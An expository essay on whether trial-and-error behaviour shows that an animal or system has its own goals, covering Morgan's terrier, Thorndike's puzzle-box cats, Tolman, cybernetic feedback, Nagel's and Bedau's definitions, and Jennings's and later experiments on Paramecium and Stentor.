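# Trial and error as evidence that an animal or system has goals of its own

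## Trial and error in animal learning and the dispute over it

Trial and error is behaviour in which an animal, a person or a machine makes varied attempts until some result ends them. A cat shut in a crate squeezes at the gaps, claws the bars, bites whatever is loose, and stops when it gets out. The cat usually learns something that makes its next escape faster. But trial and error does not require learning, and some animals go on trying in the same way for years without getting any better.

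The cat appears to be working towards an outcome, or goal, and it is natural to suppose that it has this goal in mind. Psychologists have argued about that supposition since the 1890s. They also disagree about whether a goal has to exist inside the animal in some form, or whether it is enough that the behaviour reliably tends towards one outcome. The early evidence came from a terrier at a garden gate and a dozen hungry cats.

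### Morgan's terrier and Morgan's Canon

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan described in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* how his fox terrier, Tony, let himself out into the road by putting his head under the latch of the iron gate, lifting it, and waiting for the gate to swing open. Morgan had watched the habit form and did not think Tony understood latches, although a visitor would have said that the dog did.

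At first Tony ran up and down the low wall beside the gate, putting his head out between the bars in different places for three or four minutes. He paid the gate no special attention, though he had gone out by it many times. Eventually he happened to put his head out under the latch and lifted it. He drew back and was already looking out somewhere else when he noticed the gate swinging and bolted out. From then on Morgan waited at each outing for the dog to lift the latch himself. It took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings before Tony went straight to the right gap. Morgan used the phrase "trial and error" for another skill, carrying a heavy-knobbed stick by the end near the knob, which Tony learned over an afternoon.

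In the story of the gate, Morgan did not think that Tony was trying to get out at first. The dog seemed only to be gazing at the road. An observer who knows how the story ends will count every poke of the head as a failed attempt to open the gate, but if Morgan was right, the observer is wrong to describe the early ones as attempts.

Morgan also passed on a student's report of a staghound that scratched all over a yard door until a paw happened to strike the latch. The dog got in this way for about three years but had as much trouble with the door at the end as at the beginning. So an animal can repeatedly vary its attempts and succeed without showing any sign of learning.

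The rule now known as Morgan's Canon came from cases like Tony's. Morgan held that we may not interpret an action as the work of a "higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the work of one lower in the psychological scale. He later reworded the rule in terms of processes, and added that it does not exclude the higher interpretation where we have independent evidence that the animal is capable of the higher process. In Tony's case, the higher faculty in question was reason, a general conception of means and ends, and the lower was what Morgan called intelligence, which is profiting from experience by association.

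The Canon limits what a careful observer may claim, but when two explanations fit the facts, it cannot show that the simpler one is true. Morgan did not base it on simplicity, which he called "no necessary criterion" of truth, and he pointed out that creation by decree is a simpler story than evolution. He argued instead that higher faculties evolve out of lower ones, so any given animal may be at a stage where the higher ones have not yet appeared. That is a good reason not to assume an animal has higher faculties, but a rather weak reason to deny that it does.

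Morgan himself was inconsistent in how he used his Canon, which he first proposed to a congress of psychologists in 1892 and restated in his 1894 book. *Building a science of animal minds*, Fitzpatrick and Goodrich's history of the Canon, points out that he sometimes used it to call the higher explanation unsupported and sometimes to endorse the lower one. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich read it mainly as a call for experiments on how behaviour develops. Tony's case supports their reading, since his three weeks of fumbling would count against his having understood the latch even without the Canon.

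### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

*Animal Intelligence* (1911), by the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, reprinted the experiments he had first published in 1898. Thorndike dismissed anecdotes about clever pets and wanted conditions that anyone could repeat. He complained that dogs get lost hundreds of times and nobody writes to a scientific magazine, but when one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, the story spreads at once.

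Thorndike built wooden crates, most of them about 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high, each with a door that some simple act would open. In box A the cat had to pull a wire loop hanging at the front. Box C had a wooden button to turn, and box G had a thumb latch that worked only if the cat also pushed the door. Box K needed three separate acts. Box Z had no mechanism for the cat to work, so he opened it himself whenever the cat licked itself or, with other cats, scratched itself.

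He put very hungry cats into these boxes, one at a time, with food outside in plain sight. He timed how long each cat took to perform the act that opened the door. A cat that escaped could eat, and he later put it back in for another trial. If a cat failed for long enough, he took it out without feeding it.

Most of the cats struggled continuously for eight or ten minutes, clawing, biting and squeezing. Eventually a paw caught the loop. Cat 12 had 24 trials in box A. The first eight took 160, 30, 90, 60, 15, 28, 20 and 30 seconds, and the last eight took between 5 and 10 seconds each. The cat's average time fell from 54 seconds over the first eight trials to 14 over the next eight and 7 over the last eight.

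Thorndike took this gradual fall as evidence against what he called reasoning or inference and later psychologists would call insight, a sudden grasp of how something works. Once a cat understood the box, it should escape at once on every later trial, so its times should drop suddenly and stay low. He granted that a very simple act might produce such a drop without any reasoning, but he looked for one in complex or ill-defined acts and never found it. Two of his cats got out of the thumb-latch box several times and then failed, which is hard to explain if they had ever worked out what to do. Pulling the loop with a cat's paw did not help it learn, and neither did letting it watch another cat escape.

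Morgan reviewed the experiments in 1898, and Fitzpatrick and Goodrich quote him agreeing that the curves contain no evidence of reasoning. But he thought a starving kitten in a cramped cage was more likely to hiss than to think, and that the cat had no chance to understand the device where the string ran out of sight and the bolt was hidden. More recent tests of insight try to teach animals the component skills first. In *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman*, Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues (2026) taught pigeons to steer a figure round barriers on a touchscreen and, separately, to send it through portals, before setting them new puzzles.

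Another complaint about learning curves doesn't apply to Thorndike. According to *Slow or sudden*, a 2022 review, averaging the curves of many animals makes learning look gradual when individual animals often improve abruptly. Thorndike plotted each cat separately. Even so, Cat 12's curve is not very smooth. Most of the fall in escape time comes within five trials, with a bad relapse on the third. Thorndike attributed such early jumps to luck, which seems fair, because the first few successes may all be accidents. His curves are strong evidence against the view that a cat understood the loop after one escape, but much weaker evidence about whether a cat clawing at the loop on its twentieth trial expected to eat.

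### The law of effect

Thorndike generalized his explanation as the law of effect. Under this law, of several responses to the same situation, those "accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction to the animal" become, other things being equal, "more firmly connected with the situation", so they are more likely to recur when the situation does. Discomfort weakens the connection in the same way, and greater satisfaction or discomfort changes it more.

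Thorndike knew that his law depended heavily on the word "satisfaction". He defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to "attain and preserve". This definition leaves out feelings but reintroduces something like pursuit. The law assumes that an animal already welcomes some states and avoids others, and Thorndike admitted that only observation could establish precisely which ones.

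*Thorndike's Law 2.0* separates the law into two parts, what the animal learns and how it learns it. The animal learns a link between a situation and an act, in this case between being inside the box and clawing at the loop. The good outcome belongs only to the second part, as what strengthens the link. The fish strengthened the link on earlier trials, but strictly speaking, nothing the cat has learned under this law is about fish.

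### Two readings of the same cat

On one reading, the struggling cat has a goal. It keeps going when an attempt fails, switches to another, and stops when it is free. The American psychologist Edward Tolman later based a definition of purpose on these features. This reading also fits ordinary speech, since it is hard to describe the scene for long without the word "trying".

On the other reading, trial and error is a blind process that strengthens whatever happened to work. Hunger and confinement set off a range of movements, mostly inherited. One of them opens the door, and the pleasure that follows makes the animal more likely to repeat it in that situation. Thorndike flatly rejected the idea that a difficulty by itself tends to make an animal act to end it. In his view, the difficulty is only a stimulus, and relief only strengthens the connection between the situation and the movement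 that brought relief. This process requires no foresight, and some computer learning algorithms work on much the same principle.

The practised cat's clawing at the loop is a habit if the sight of the box sets it off regardless of how much the cat now wants fish. The cat has a represented goal if some state inside it stands for escape, or for the fish, and guides its paw before it has got either. To plan, the cat would also have to work out, from some model of how the box behaves, that pulling the loop will open the door, and pull it for that reason. Thorndike's curves bear mainly on planning. A cat could be very bad at planning and still claw at the loop because it expects fish.

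Thorndike saw the gap. Thorndike listed what might be in the cat's mind as it performs the act, including a desire to get out, a representation of itself pulling the loop and a representation of the taste of the food. He then asked whether any of the representations did any work. One experiment suggested not. Three cats that had repeatedly gone into a box through its door, clawed their way out and eaten began after 18 to 37 trials to walk in of their own accord. Three others, which Thorndike dropped in through a hole in the top, never went in by themselves after 50 to 75 trials, although being in the box had led to fish just as reliably. He concluded that the thought of being inside was not enough, and that a cat needs an impulse it has already acted on. (The dropped cats may also just have disliked being dropped.)

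Another experiment suggested to Thorndike that cats might have ideas. Every two minutes he clapped his hands and said that he must feed those cats, and ten seconds later he brought fish to the top of the cage. After thirty to sixty trials, the cats were climbing the netting before he moved. He thought the signal made them think of the coming fish, but he allowed that it might have become linked directly to the climbing. He gave no final decision on whether animals lack ideas altogether.

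Morgan's lower explanation always credited the animal with more than Thorndike's did, as a dispute over another dog showed. Nearly every morning this dog chased a rabbit along a curved shrubbery until the rabbit escaped into a drain. One day the dog took the short cut to the drain and caught the rabbit there. Morgan suggested that the sight of the rabbit called up the idea of the drain. L. T. Hobhouse, who ran animal experiments of his own, objected that the dog wanted to catch the rabbit, not the drain, so it needed the thought that the rabbit would shortly be there. Morgan replied that he had meant such an expectation all along. So an animal whose behaviour fits Morgan's lower explanation, without reasoning, can still act on an expected outcome.

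### Four separate questions

Much of the dispute comes from treating four questions as one: whether the behaviour persists and varies, whether the animal registers success, whether it expects the outcome, and whether the goal is its own.

An observer can see persistence and variation, and most of Thorndike's cats showed plenty of both, but neither reveals what the behaviour is for. Thorndike noticed that his cats took little interest in the food and seemed simply to want to get out, whereas his dogs worked at the front of the box, where the food was.

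An animal registers success if a successful attempt leaves it in a different state from a failed one, and that difference affects what it does next. Cat 12 meets this condition because its escape times fell. The staghound is harder to judge. It stopped scratching when the door opened, but perhaps only because there was no longer a door in front of it.

Escape times cannot show whether the cat expects anything. A cat with a firm habit and a cat that expects fish will both escape in seven seconds. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the outcome, or its value to the animal, and see whether the clawing changes too.

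The remaining question is whether the goal is autonomous, meaning that it belongs to the animal itself rather than merely being assigned by an observer, trainer or designer. In Thorndike's box Z, cats learned to lick themselves to get out, and over the trials the lick shrank to a turn of the head and a flick or two of the tongue. Thorndike chose the licking requirement and arranged for the cats to be hungry, but the hunger was still their own.

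## Persistence and variation as a definition of purpose

Thorndike's cats visibly persisted and varied their attempts, and several psychologists and philosophers have proposed that having a purpose consists in doing just that. The psychologist and philosopher William James gave the best-known illustration in 1890. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if someone lays a card over its poles, the filings press against the card forever and never go round the edge. James wrote that Romeo wants Juliet as the filings want the magnet, and that he goes to her just as directly if nothing is in the way. But when a wall stands between them, Romeo climbs it or finds some other way round. His end is fixed and he can change his path indefinitely, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block it.

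James contrasted bubbles with a frog in the same way. Bubbles rising through a pail of water get stuck under an upturned jar, although moving down a little would free them. A frog under the same jar explores until it happens to swim down and round the rim. The frog's behaviour is closer to trial and error than Romeo's, because the frog has to search for the way out.

For James, varied means were only a sign of purpose. He thought an action was purposeful because an idea of the end helped to steer it before the end came about. As he knew, blind mechanism can also produce useful results, as in digestion or plant growth, so physiologists wanted a harder test before they credited a headless frog's spinal cord with intelligence. If acid irritates the frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. So a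 headless frog can change its means and keep its end, which makes varied means look like a less reliable sign of purpose than the Romeo example suggests.

In the 1920s the British psychologist William McDougall listed marks of purposive behaviour. Such behaviour starts with some spontaneity, continues after the stimulus that set it off has ended, varies in direction, and stops once it has brought about a particular kind of change. The animal also prepares for the situation it is bringing about, and improves with repetition. McDougall took these marks as evidence of a mental striving behind the behaviour, but Tolman wanted to keep them without assuming any such striving.

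### Tolman's definition

Tolman first defined purpose by persistence alone. *Instinct and Purpose* (1920) describes hunger, anger and similar states as "determining adjustments", internal states that each make a whole class of acts ready to occur. A hungry cat in a box, for example, is ready to claw, bite and squeeze. Its acts vary, but the adjustment lasts until one of them removes the stimulus that caused the adjustment. Tolman identified the purpose with the adjustment, and its fulfilment with the removal of that stimulus. Each movement brings the cat up against another part of the box, which sets off the next movement, and someone who knew enough about the cat could predict the whole sequence.

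He also borrowed a description of a Brazilian bird building a nest in a zoo. The bird bit at the air, threw sticks out of the basket it was building in, and pulled out a good part of the nest along with one badly tangled twig, but it still ended up with a neat nest.

An animal can also stop without succeeding. The cat may wear itself out, or its bruises may frighten it so much that fear replaces hunger, and it runs off and hides when the door opens. Tolman held that in these cases the activity has ended but the purpose is unfulfilled. This distinction improves on simply watching for when the struggling stops, but it depends on knowing which internal state was driving the cat.

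Ralph Barton Perry, a Harvard philosopher who had taught Tolman, thought the cat's behaviour was purposive because the cat gradually learned the successful act and dropped the others. He did not think persistence alone was enough. Tolman disagreed in 1920, arguing that even a cat that never got any faster would be acting purposively, because on every trial it "hits about until it gets out".

By 1932 Tolman had moved towards Perry's view. In the book he published that year, he wrote that any response that is docile relative to some end expresses and defines what he called a purpose. Such a response is ready "to break out into trial and error" and to select, "gradually, or suddenly", the more efficient of those trials for reaching that end. Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, reprinted an autobiographical sketch in which Tolman credited Perry with the ideas of persistence and docility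 and remarked that Thorndike's cat had shown both.

An animal shows persistence within a trial when it keeps going and changes what it does until it reaches the goal. Docility, or teachability, is improvement relative to that goal, and it usually takes several trials to show. Cat 12, which got faster, had both. Morgan's staghound never got faster and had only persistence, so it had a purpose by Tolman's 1920 standard but, as far as anyone could tell, not by his 1932 standard.

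A practised cat that goes straight to the loop shows no variation, but it still meets the definition if it is "ready" to vary, meaning that it would start clawing elsewhere if the loop stopped working. An observer may have to jam the mechanism to find out whether it would.

Docility also makes no sense until someone names the end. *A Logical Analysis of Tolman's Theory of Learning* (Lambert, 1956) treats it as a relation between an organism and a state of affairs with respect to which the organism is teachable. Cat 12 improved both at getting out and at getting to the fish, and the falling curve fits either description equally well.

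Perry himself had asked for more than this. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), he provisionally defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with what the agent expects. Tolman also wrote about expectations, but he treated them, like purposes, as dispositions to behave. Ritchie explains that Tolman's terms named different ways of behaving, not different kinds of internal event. That made the definition easy to apply, and it covered some very simple creatures. A reviewer of Tolman's *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* noted that experiments could show both persistence and docility in *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism.

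### Purpose as feedback

Engineers arrived at a different definition during the Second World War. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces it to an anti-aircraft device that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build. The device had to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell got there. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they classified behaviour in a way that applied to both machines and animals. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study only what goes into an object and what comes out, and to ignore its internal structure.

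Rosenblueth and colleagues first separated active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy of its output, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A roulette wheel is built to have no such condition. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move toward a final position. A torpedo that seeks its target does have a goal, and they called such machines intrinsically purposeful.

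The torpedo works by negative feedback. Its error, the gap between where it is and where it would have to be, controls its steering, and the steering reduces the error. A thermostat set to 20 degrees does the same for a room at 17. Too strong a correction can increase the error. If a controller corrects at each step by *k* times the current error, the new error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. With *k* at 0.5, the error halves every time. With *k* at 1.5, the system overshoots but still closes in on the goal, and with *k* above 2, each overshoot is bigger than the last. Rosenblueth and his co-authors saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

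This account removed the old worry that goals require a future event to cause a present one. The torpedo's current error causes it to turn, and the later collision plays no part.

Feedback need not always operate during the movement. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the strike. But it sees the frog beforehand, and Rosenblueth and colleagues held that all purposeful behaviour needs some signals from the goal at some time.

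The puzzle-box cat fits this account rather loosely. A torpedo's error has a size and a direction, which determine which way the torpedo turns. The cat learns from a failed bite only that it is still shut in, and it has to try something else because the failure doesn't indicate what would work. The account also leaves out the improvement between trials, which was half of Tolman's definition.

### Marbles, pendulums and Nagel's condition

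Many things persist towards an end by varied routes without wanting anything. *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (Hull, 1937) quotes the behaviourist Albert Weiss on raindrops. A drop may fall from leaf to leaf, soak into the soil, and reach a rill, then a brook and a river, and virtually every drop eventually reaches the ocean. One could call the ocean the drop's purpose and each leaf a means to it. Weiss meant this as a comment on what people call purposive behaviour in general.

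Philosophers usually discuss the example of a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom whichever way it is pushed. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the standard terms for this behaviour. As Bedau explains them in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to whatever threatens to keep it from the goal. The marble's behaviour meets both definitions.

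Rosenblueth and colleagues could answer that the marble is passive, because the energy of its return comes from the push. But their examples of passive behaviour were a thrown object and the soaring flight of a bird, which uses energy from the air. A hawk looking for mice would then have no purpose while it soared on a rising current without flapping its wings.

Nagel instead required the variables governing the behaviour to be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. His model case was the blood's water content, which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. The requirement was meant to exclude the marble, because its distance from the bottom fixes the force that pulls it back, and to include a steam engine with a governor. The governor's arms spread as the engine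 speeds up, which reduces the steam supply, but if someone disconnects the governor, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed.

Bedau considered the possible meanings of this condition. If it requires only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because the local temperature changes its length. Most real pendulums do too. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a magnet under its steel bob meets it. If those forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles don't meet it, since each responds only to the water in the blood. If the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring ones, no working goal-directed system meets it, because such a system's job is to make the two balance.

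Nagel's last version therefore made an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau replied that someone could smash the bowl. The disturbance and the restoring force would then be independent, just as they are when someone unhooks the governor, so the marble meets Nagel's definition of purpose after all.

This seems a little hasty. An unhooked governor can still respond to speed if something turns it, and the engine can still run, whereas a smashed bowl leaves no working parts to reconnect. But that difference is in how the two are built, and an observer who sees only that each system is pushed and then returns to its earlier state would miss it. Anyone who defends Nagel this way can therefore no longer identify purpose from behaviour alone.

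| Definition | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat | Puzzle-box cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence and plasticity alone | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Persistence with docility | Fails: it never improves | Fails: it corrects but does not learn | Passes if its escape times fall |
| Active behaviour under negative feedback | Fails: the push supplies the energy | Passes, if the heater counts as part of it | Passes weakly: it senses only that it is still shut in |
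| Nagel's independent variables | Fails as Nagel intended, passes according to Bedau | Passes | Passes: a cat in a shut box could also sit still |

Docility, the ability to learn by trial and error, is the only criterion that separates the cat from the thermostat, and a thermostat that tried different heating schedules and kept the cheaper ones would meet it too.

One could also accept that marbles have goals, but Nagel pointed out that the term "goal" would then apply to nearly every process and would no longer distinguish some processes from others. Or one could say that a system has a goal only if people care where it ends up. Bedau objects that undiscovered animals have goals nobody cares about, and that caring where a marble ends up does not give it a goal. He concludes that no purely descriptive account can work, because a goal has to involve something of value.

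### Targets that do not exist

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the American philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the feedback account. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Some of the dispute was about wording. Taylor noted that, by their definition, a still object "behaves" if the things around it are moving. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there seemed to be little, if anything, in their earlier paper that he did not object to.

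The more serious problem was that animals and people can pursue things that are not there. An alchemist may spend a lifetime looking for the philosopher's stone, and a cat may wait at an empty mousehole. There is no stone or mouse to send out signals, so neither the alchemist nor the cat can reach a "definite correlation" with it. If purpose requires signals from the goal, neither of them has a purpose, yet both seem to be clear cases of purposeful behavior.

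A defender of feedback can reply that the signals never came from the goal. A thermostat set to 25 degrees in a draughty house will run the heating all winter, although the room never reaches 25, because the gap between a reading and a setting inside the device drives the heating. This reply works, and the core of the original theory can survive it, because error still controls output.

But this makes the goal depend on a setting inside the system, and Rosenblueth and his co-authors had proposed to define purpose without referring to a system's internal workings.

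After critics rebuked Taylor for offering no solution of his own, he replied in a rejoinder that purposive behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. Because beliefs can be false, this account allows for behaviour directed at a target that isn't there. Taylor used both "desire" and "belief" broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he had never thought about the chair. It is much harder to say whether a cat clawing at a loop has a belief even in this broad sense.

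Another reply, from the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, is that behaviour is directed to a goal if it would reach that goal under a wide range of conditions. On this view, the cat at the empty hole is hunting because it would catch a mouse if one came out.

### Behaviour that fits several goals

In 1959 the American philosopher Israel Scheffler showed that a definition of purpose that allows for absent targets counts too many things as goals. A cat waiting at a mousehole would catch a mouse if one appeared, but it would also get some cream if a bowl of cream appeared. Its behaviour fits both outcomes, yet nobody thinks it is crouching there to get cream.

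Taylor had raised a related difficulty about machines, doubting that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo hits a ship, explodes and leaves wreckage on the seabed, so why is the ship the goal and not the seabed? The feedback account has a good answer, which is that the torpedo steers back if a current pushes it off its course to the ship but makes no correction to improve its chances of reaching the seabed.

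Interventions like this can separate goals in animals too. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water over the day. Artificial lights can show that the plankton are responding to light, but the benefit of the movement is something else. Wright thought it was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely safety from predators. An observer who never altered the light could not have distinguished the response to light from the benefit.

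The puzzle-box cat's goal is harder to identify. Getting out, reaching the fish and becoming less hungry normally happen together, so watching more escapes from the same box would not show which of them is the goal. Tolman did not settle on one. He wrote that the cat hits about for the sake of getting out, but he also identified the stimulus behind its struggles as hunger, which getting out does not remove.

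Scheffler suggested looking at the past instead. A baby may at first cry only from discomfort. If crying has brought its mother before, and the baby cries now because of that, one can say that it is crying in order to bring her, even on an evening when she is out. This deals with both the missing target and the surplus goals, since the mother's earlier visits did happen and did not involve a bowl of cream. The account is close to the law of effect, and it gives docility a larger role than persistence. But it does not cover a cat on its first trial, which struggles as hard as it ever will despite having no history with the box.

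### Persistence and plasticity in current biology

Biologists and philosophers still use persistence and plasticity to describe goal-directed behaviour, but they do not agree that the two define it. A 2023 survey by Dresow and Love found no consensus on what "goal-directedness" means in biology. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), who quote the survey in *Mistakes in action*, class persistence and plasticity as the behaviourist description and prefer one based on whether an action can be mistaken. Researchers have also developed formal measures of goal-directedness, some for artificial agents.

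Okasha doubts that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, meaning a class that exists in nature whether or not people find it useful. He points out that Nagel and his opponents assumed they already knew which processes were goal-directed and tested their definitions against that list. Yet biologists do not use "goal-directed" as a technical term. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis. Nagel noted that people before Newton had regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed too.

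Okasha also rejects one of the main reasons for wanting a behavioural definition. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that an evolved program inside the organism makes a process goal-directed, and that feedback only makes the process more precise. Nagel objected that nobody can observe the program, so people must use something else to judge whether a process is goal-directed. Okasha replies that Nagel confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people find out that it is. Persistence and variation may be very good evidence of a goal, as James thought, even if having a goal consists in something else.

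Hill and colleagues also distinguish being goal-directed from having a goal. They count blood clotting as goal-directed because it starts in response to a marker of injury and can go wrong by happening too late or in the wrong place. But they do not suppose that platelets, the cell fragments that form the clot, have anything like a belief or a desire.

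## Trial and error in single cells

Although they have no nervous system, some single-celled organisms vary what they do until an irritation stops, much as Thorndike's cats did. The American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings, who watched these organisms for years, called their behavior "trial and error," a phrase he borrowed from Morgan. In *Contributions to the Study of the Behavior of Lower Organisms* (1904), he compared them to Morgan's dog, which kept changing its grip on a walking stick until the stick went through a gap in a fence. Anyone who defines purpose by persistence and variation has to decide whether these cells have purposes too.

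### The avoiding reaction

*Paramecium* is a slipper-shaped cell covered in cilia, tiny hairs that beat like oars. A groove down one side leads to its mouth. The cell spins as it swims, so it travels in a narrow spiral. Its cilia draw in a cone of water from just ahead, which lets it sample the water before entering it.

If that water is too hot or too cold, or contains a strong chemical, *Paramecium* reverses its cilia and backs away. It then spins more slowly and veers more sharply towards the side away from its mouth. This swings its front end round in a circle, so it draws in water from many directions in turn. Once the water no longer irritates it, the cell swims forward in whatever direction it is then facing. It can't detect a solid obstacle by sampling the water, so it has to set off repeatedly until it finds a clear path. Jennings called this behaviour the avoiding reaction.

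The same reaction explains how the cells gather in places that suit them. Jennings (1906), in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms*, described putting a drop of very weak acid into water full of Paramecia. The drop soon filled with cells, though the acid had not attracted them. When he marked a ring on the glass above, as many cells passed under it before he added the acid as afterwards. They swam into the acid by chance and did not react to it. At the far edge they met plain water, gave the avoiding reaction, and so stayed in the drop.

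A change for the worse usually sets off the reaction. Paramecia at 30 degrees reacted when they swam into warmer water but not when they swam into cooler water, and at 20 degrees they did the opposite. They normally avoided a certain weak salt solution, but they collected in it if Jennings surrounded it with a stronger one. So the response depends on where the cell has just been as well as on where it is. There are exceptions at the extremes. In water at 38 degrees, the cells backed, turned and set off again for two or three minutes until they died.

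### Loeb's forced movements

Most biologists of the time explained such movements by tropisms, an idea that the physiologist Jacques Loeb took from botany. Some plants turn their leaves until the light falls on them evenly, and Loeb thought that a stimulus stronger on one side of an animal similarly forced many of its movements. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, trace the dispute between Loeb and Jennings to this idea.

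According to the theory, a single cell steers like a rowing boat. Suppose heat comes from the left and makes the cilia on that side beat harder. The cell turns right until both sides are equally warm. It then faces directly away from the heat and swims off as usual. If heat weakened the beat instead, the cell would turn towards the source. This process involves no trial and error, because the position of the stimulus determines the turn.

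Jennings tested this by touching Paramecia with a very fine glass point. The cell turned away from the point when he touched its mouth side, and turned in the same direction, now towards the point, when he touched the opposite side. He also dropped cells straight into salt solution, which affected every side equally. Loeb's theory doesn't explain why they would turn in that case, but they gave the full avoiding reaction.

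The two accounts could also be compared on the same experiment. Another researcher, Mendelssohn, had heated one end of a trough of Paramecia to 38 degrees and kept the other at 26, and the cells had moved to the cooler end within 5 to 15 minutes. He explained this by unequal beating of the cilia. Jennings built a similar apparatus and watched individual cells of *Oxytricha*, which creeps along surfaces without spinning, so it is easier to follow. The group moved away from the heat fairly steadily, but each cell in the heated water repeatedly backed up and turned to its right until it happened to get out.

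These results are strong evidence against Loeb's theory for the cells that Jennings studied, though Jennings thought the theory partly fitted the way such cells respond to an electric current. He held that nobody could verify any claim about consciousness in animals, for or against. Gershman and colleagues note that he too was looking for mechanisms.

The avoiding reaction is quite mechanical. *Paramecium* makes much the same movements whatever the trouble is, and Jennings had at first described its behaviour as simple and stereotyped. The direction the cell ends up pointing does vary, but mostly because the cell spins. His observations of another cell, *Stentor roeselii*, are harder to dismiss as mechanical, because its responses themselves differ.

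### The irritated *Stentor*

*Stentor roeselii* is shaped like a trumpet. It fixes its narrow end to a water plant or debris, surrounds its lower half with a tube of mucus, and feeds by driving water towards its mouth with a ring of cilia. Jennings released carmine, a powdered red dye, into this current.

At first the cell carried on as usual and swallowed the carmine grains. Then it bent to one side, often more than once. If the grains still came, it reversed its cilia for an instant, which threw them off, and did this two or three times in quick succession. Next it contracted into its tube for about half a minute, where the carmine could not reach it but it could not feed either. When it came out and met more carmine, it contracted again at once, without first bending or reversing its cilia. It repeated this for ten or fifteen minutes, staying in the tube a little longer each time. Finally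 it contracted so violently inside the tube that its foot came loose, and it swam away and built a new tube elsewhere.

Jennings showed that the cell was not simply tired. A faint jet of water made a *Stentor* contract once but not a second time, yet under stronger stimulation it would contract repeatedly for an hour or more, so one contraction could hardly have exhausted it. A cell that had stopped contracting after repeated light touches might bend instead, so it was still sensitive to the touch. He concluded that the cell's internal state must have changed, and that five different responses to the same carmine required at least five different states.

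Jennings also thought that each response appeared because the earlier ones had failed to get rid of the carmine. His observations don't quite establish that. Irritation might build up inside the cell while the grains keep arriving, with a low level setting off bending and a higher level setting off contraction. Such a cell would go through the same sequence and stop whenever a response worked, but it would need no record of which responses had failed. Jennings correctly pointed out that the later responses are not just stronger versions of the earlier ones, but different levels of one internal state could still set off quite different movements.

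### Repeating the experiment

For decades most specialists did not believe the *Stentor* result, largely because of an experiment published in 1967 by the psychologists Reynierse and Walsh. They were looking for classical conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a neutral signal that regularly precedes something important. Their signal was a needle prod, followed by carmine. They could not obtain *Stentor roeselii*, so they used *Stentor coeruleus*, which strongly prefers to swim freely. Their cells swam off soon after the carmine arrived in all experimental conditions, without going through Jennings's sequence. Scientific American suggests that, as behaviourists, they may have thought the species did not matter, since they expected differences in behaviour to come from the environment.

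The systems biologist Jeremy Gunawardena noticed the mismatch and eventually found two colleagues willing to repeat the work on nights and weekends, without funding. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A complex hierarchy of avoidance behaviours in a single-cell eukaryote*, used the right species, from a pond on an English golf course. Carmine rarely affected their cells, so they tried several other powders and chose plastic beads two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water containing a little sodium azide. They squirted the beads at each cell through a fine glass needle, filmed the cell's response, and usually squirted more once the cell seemed to have settled.

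The 57 recordings, made on 18 days, contain all of the responses Jennings described, but few cells went through the whole sequence, so Dexter and colleagues looked for a typical order. They treated bending and changes in the cilia as one category because the two often happened together. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent or altered their cilia. Among cells that contracted and also gave one of these milder responses, the milder response came first in 40 of 44 cases, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

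The last figure is the best evidence that Jennings was right about the order. The 30 out of 44 is weaker evidence, since it counts only if a cell with no fixed order would have bent about half the time, and there is no reason to expect that. The team also had not planned a control period for each cell, although the film from before the first pulse showed one of the responses in only 10 cases out of 70. Nor could they tell whether the cells were reacting to the beads, the jet of water or a build-up of azide.

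Dexter and colleagues also found that the choice between contracting again and detaching looked like a coin toss. If a cell has the same chance *p* of detaching after every contraction, the share of cells still attached after *k* contractions is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Their data fitted this curve closely with *p* at 0.50, so about half the cells had detached after one contraction and three-quarters after two. In one recording, two cells received the same pulse and both contracted, but only one detached.

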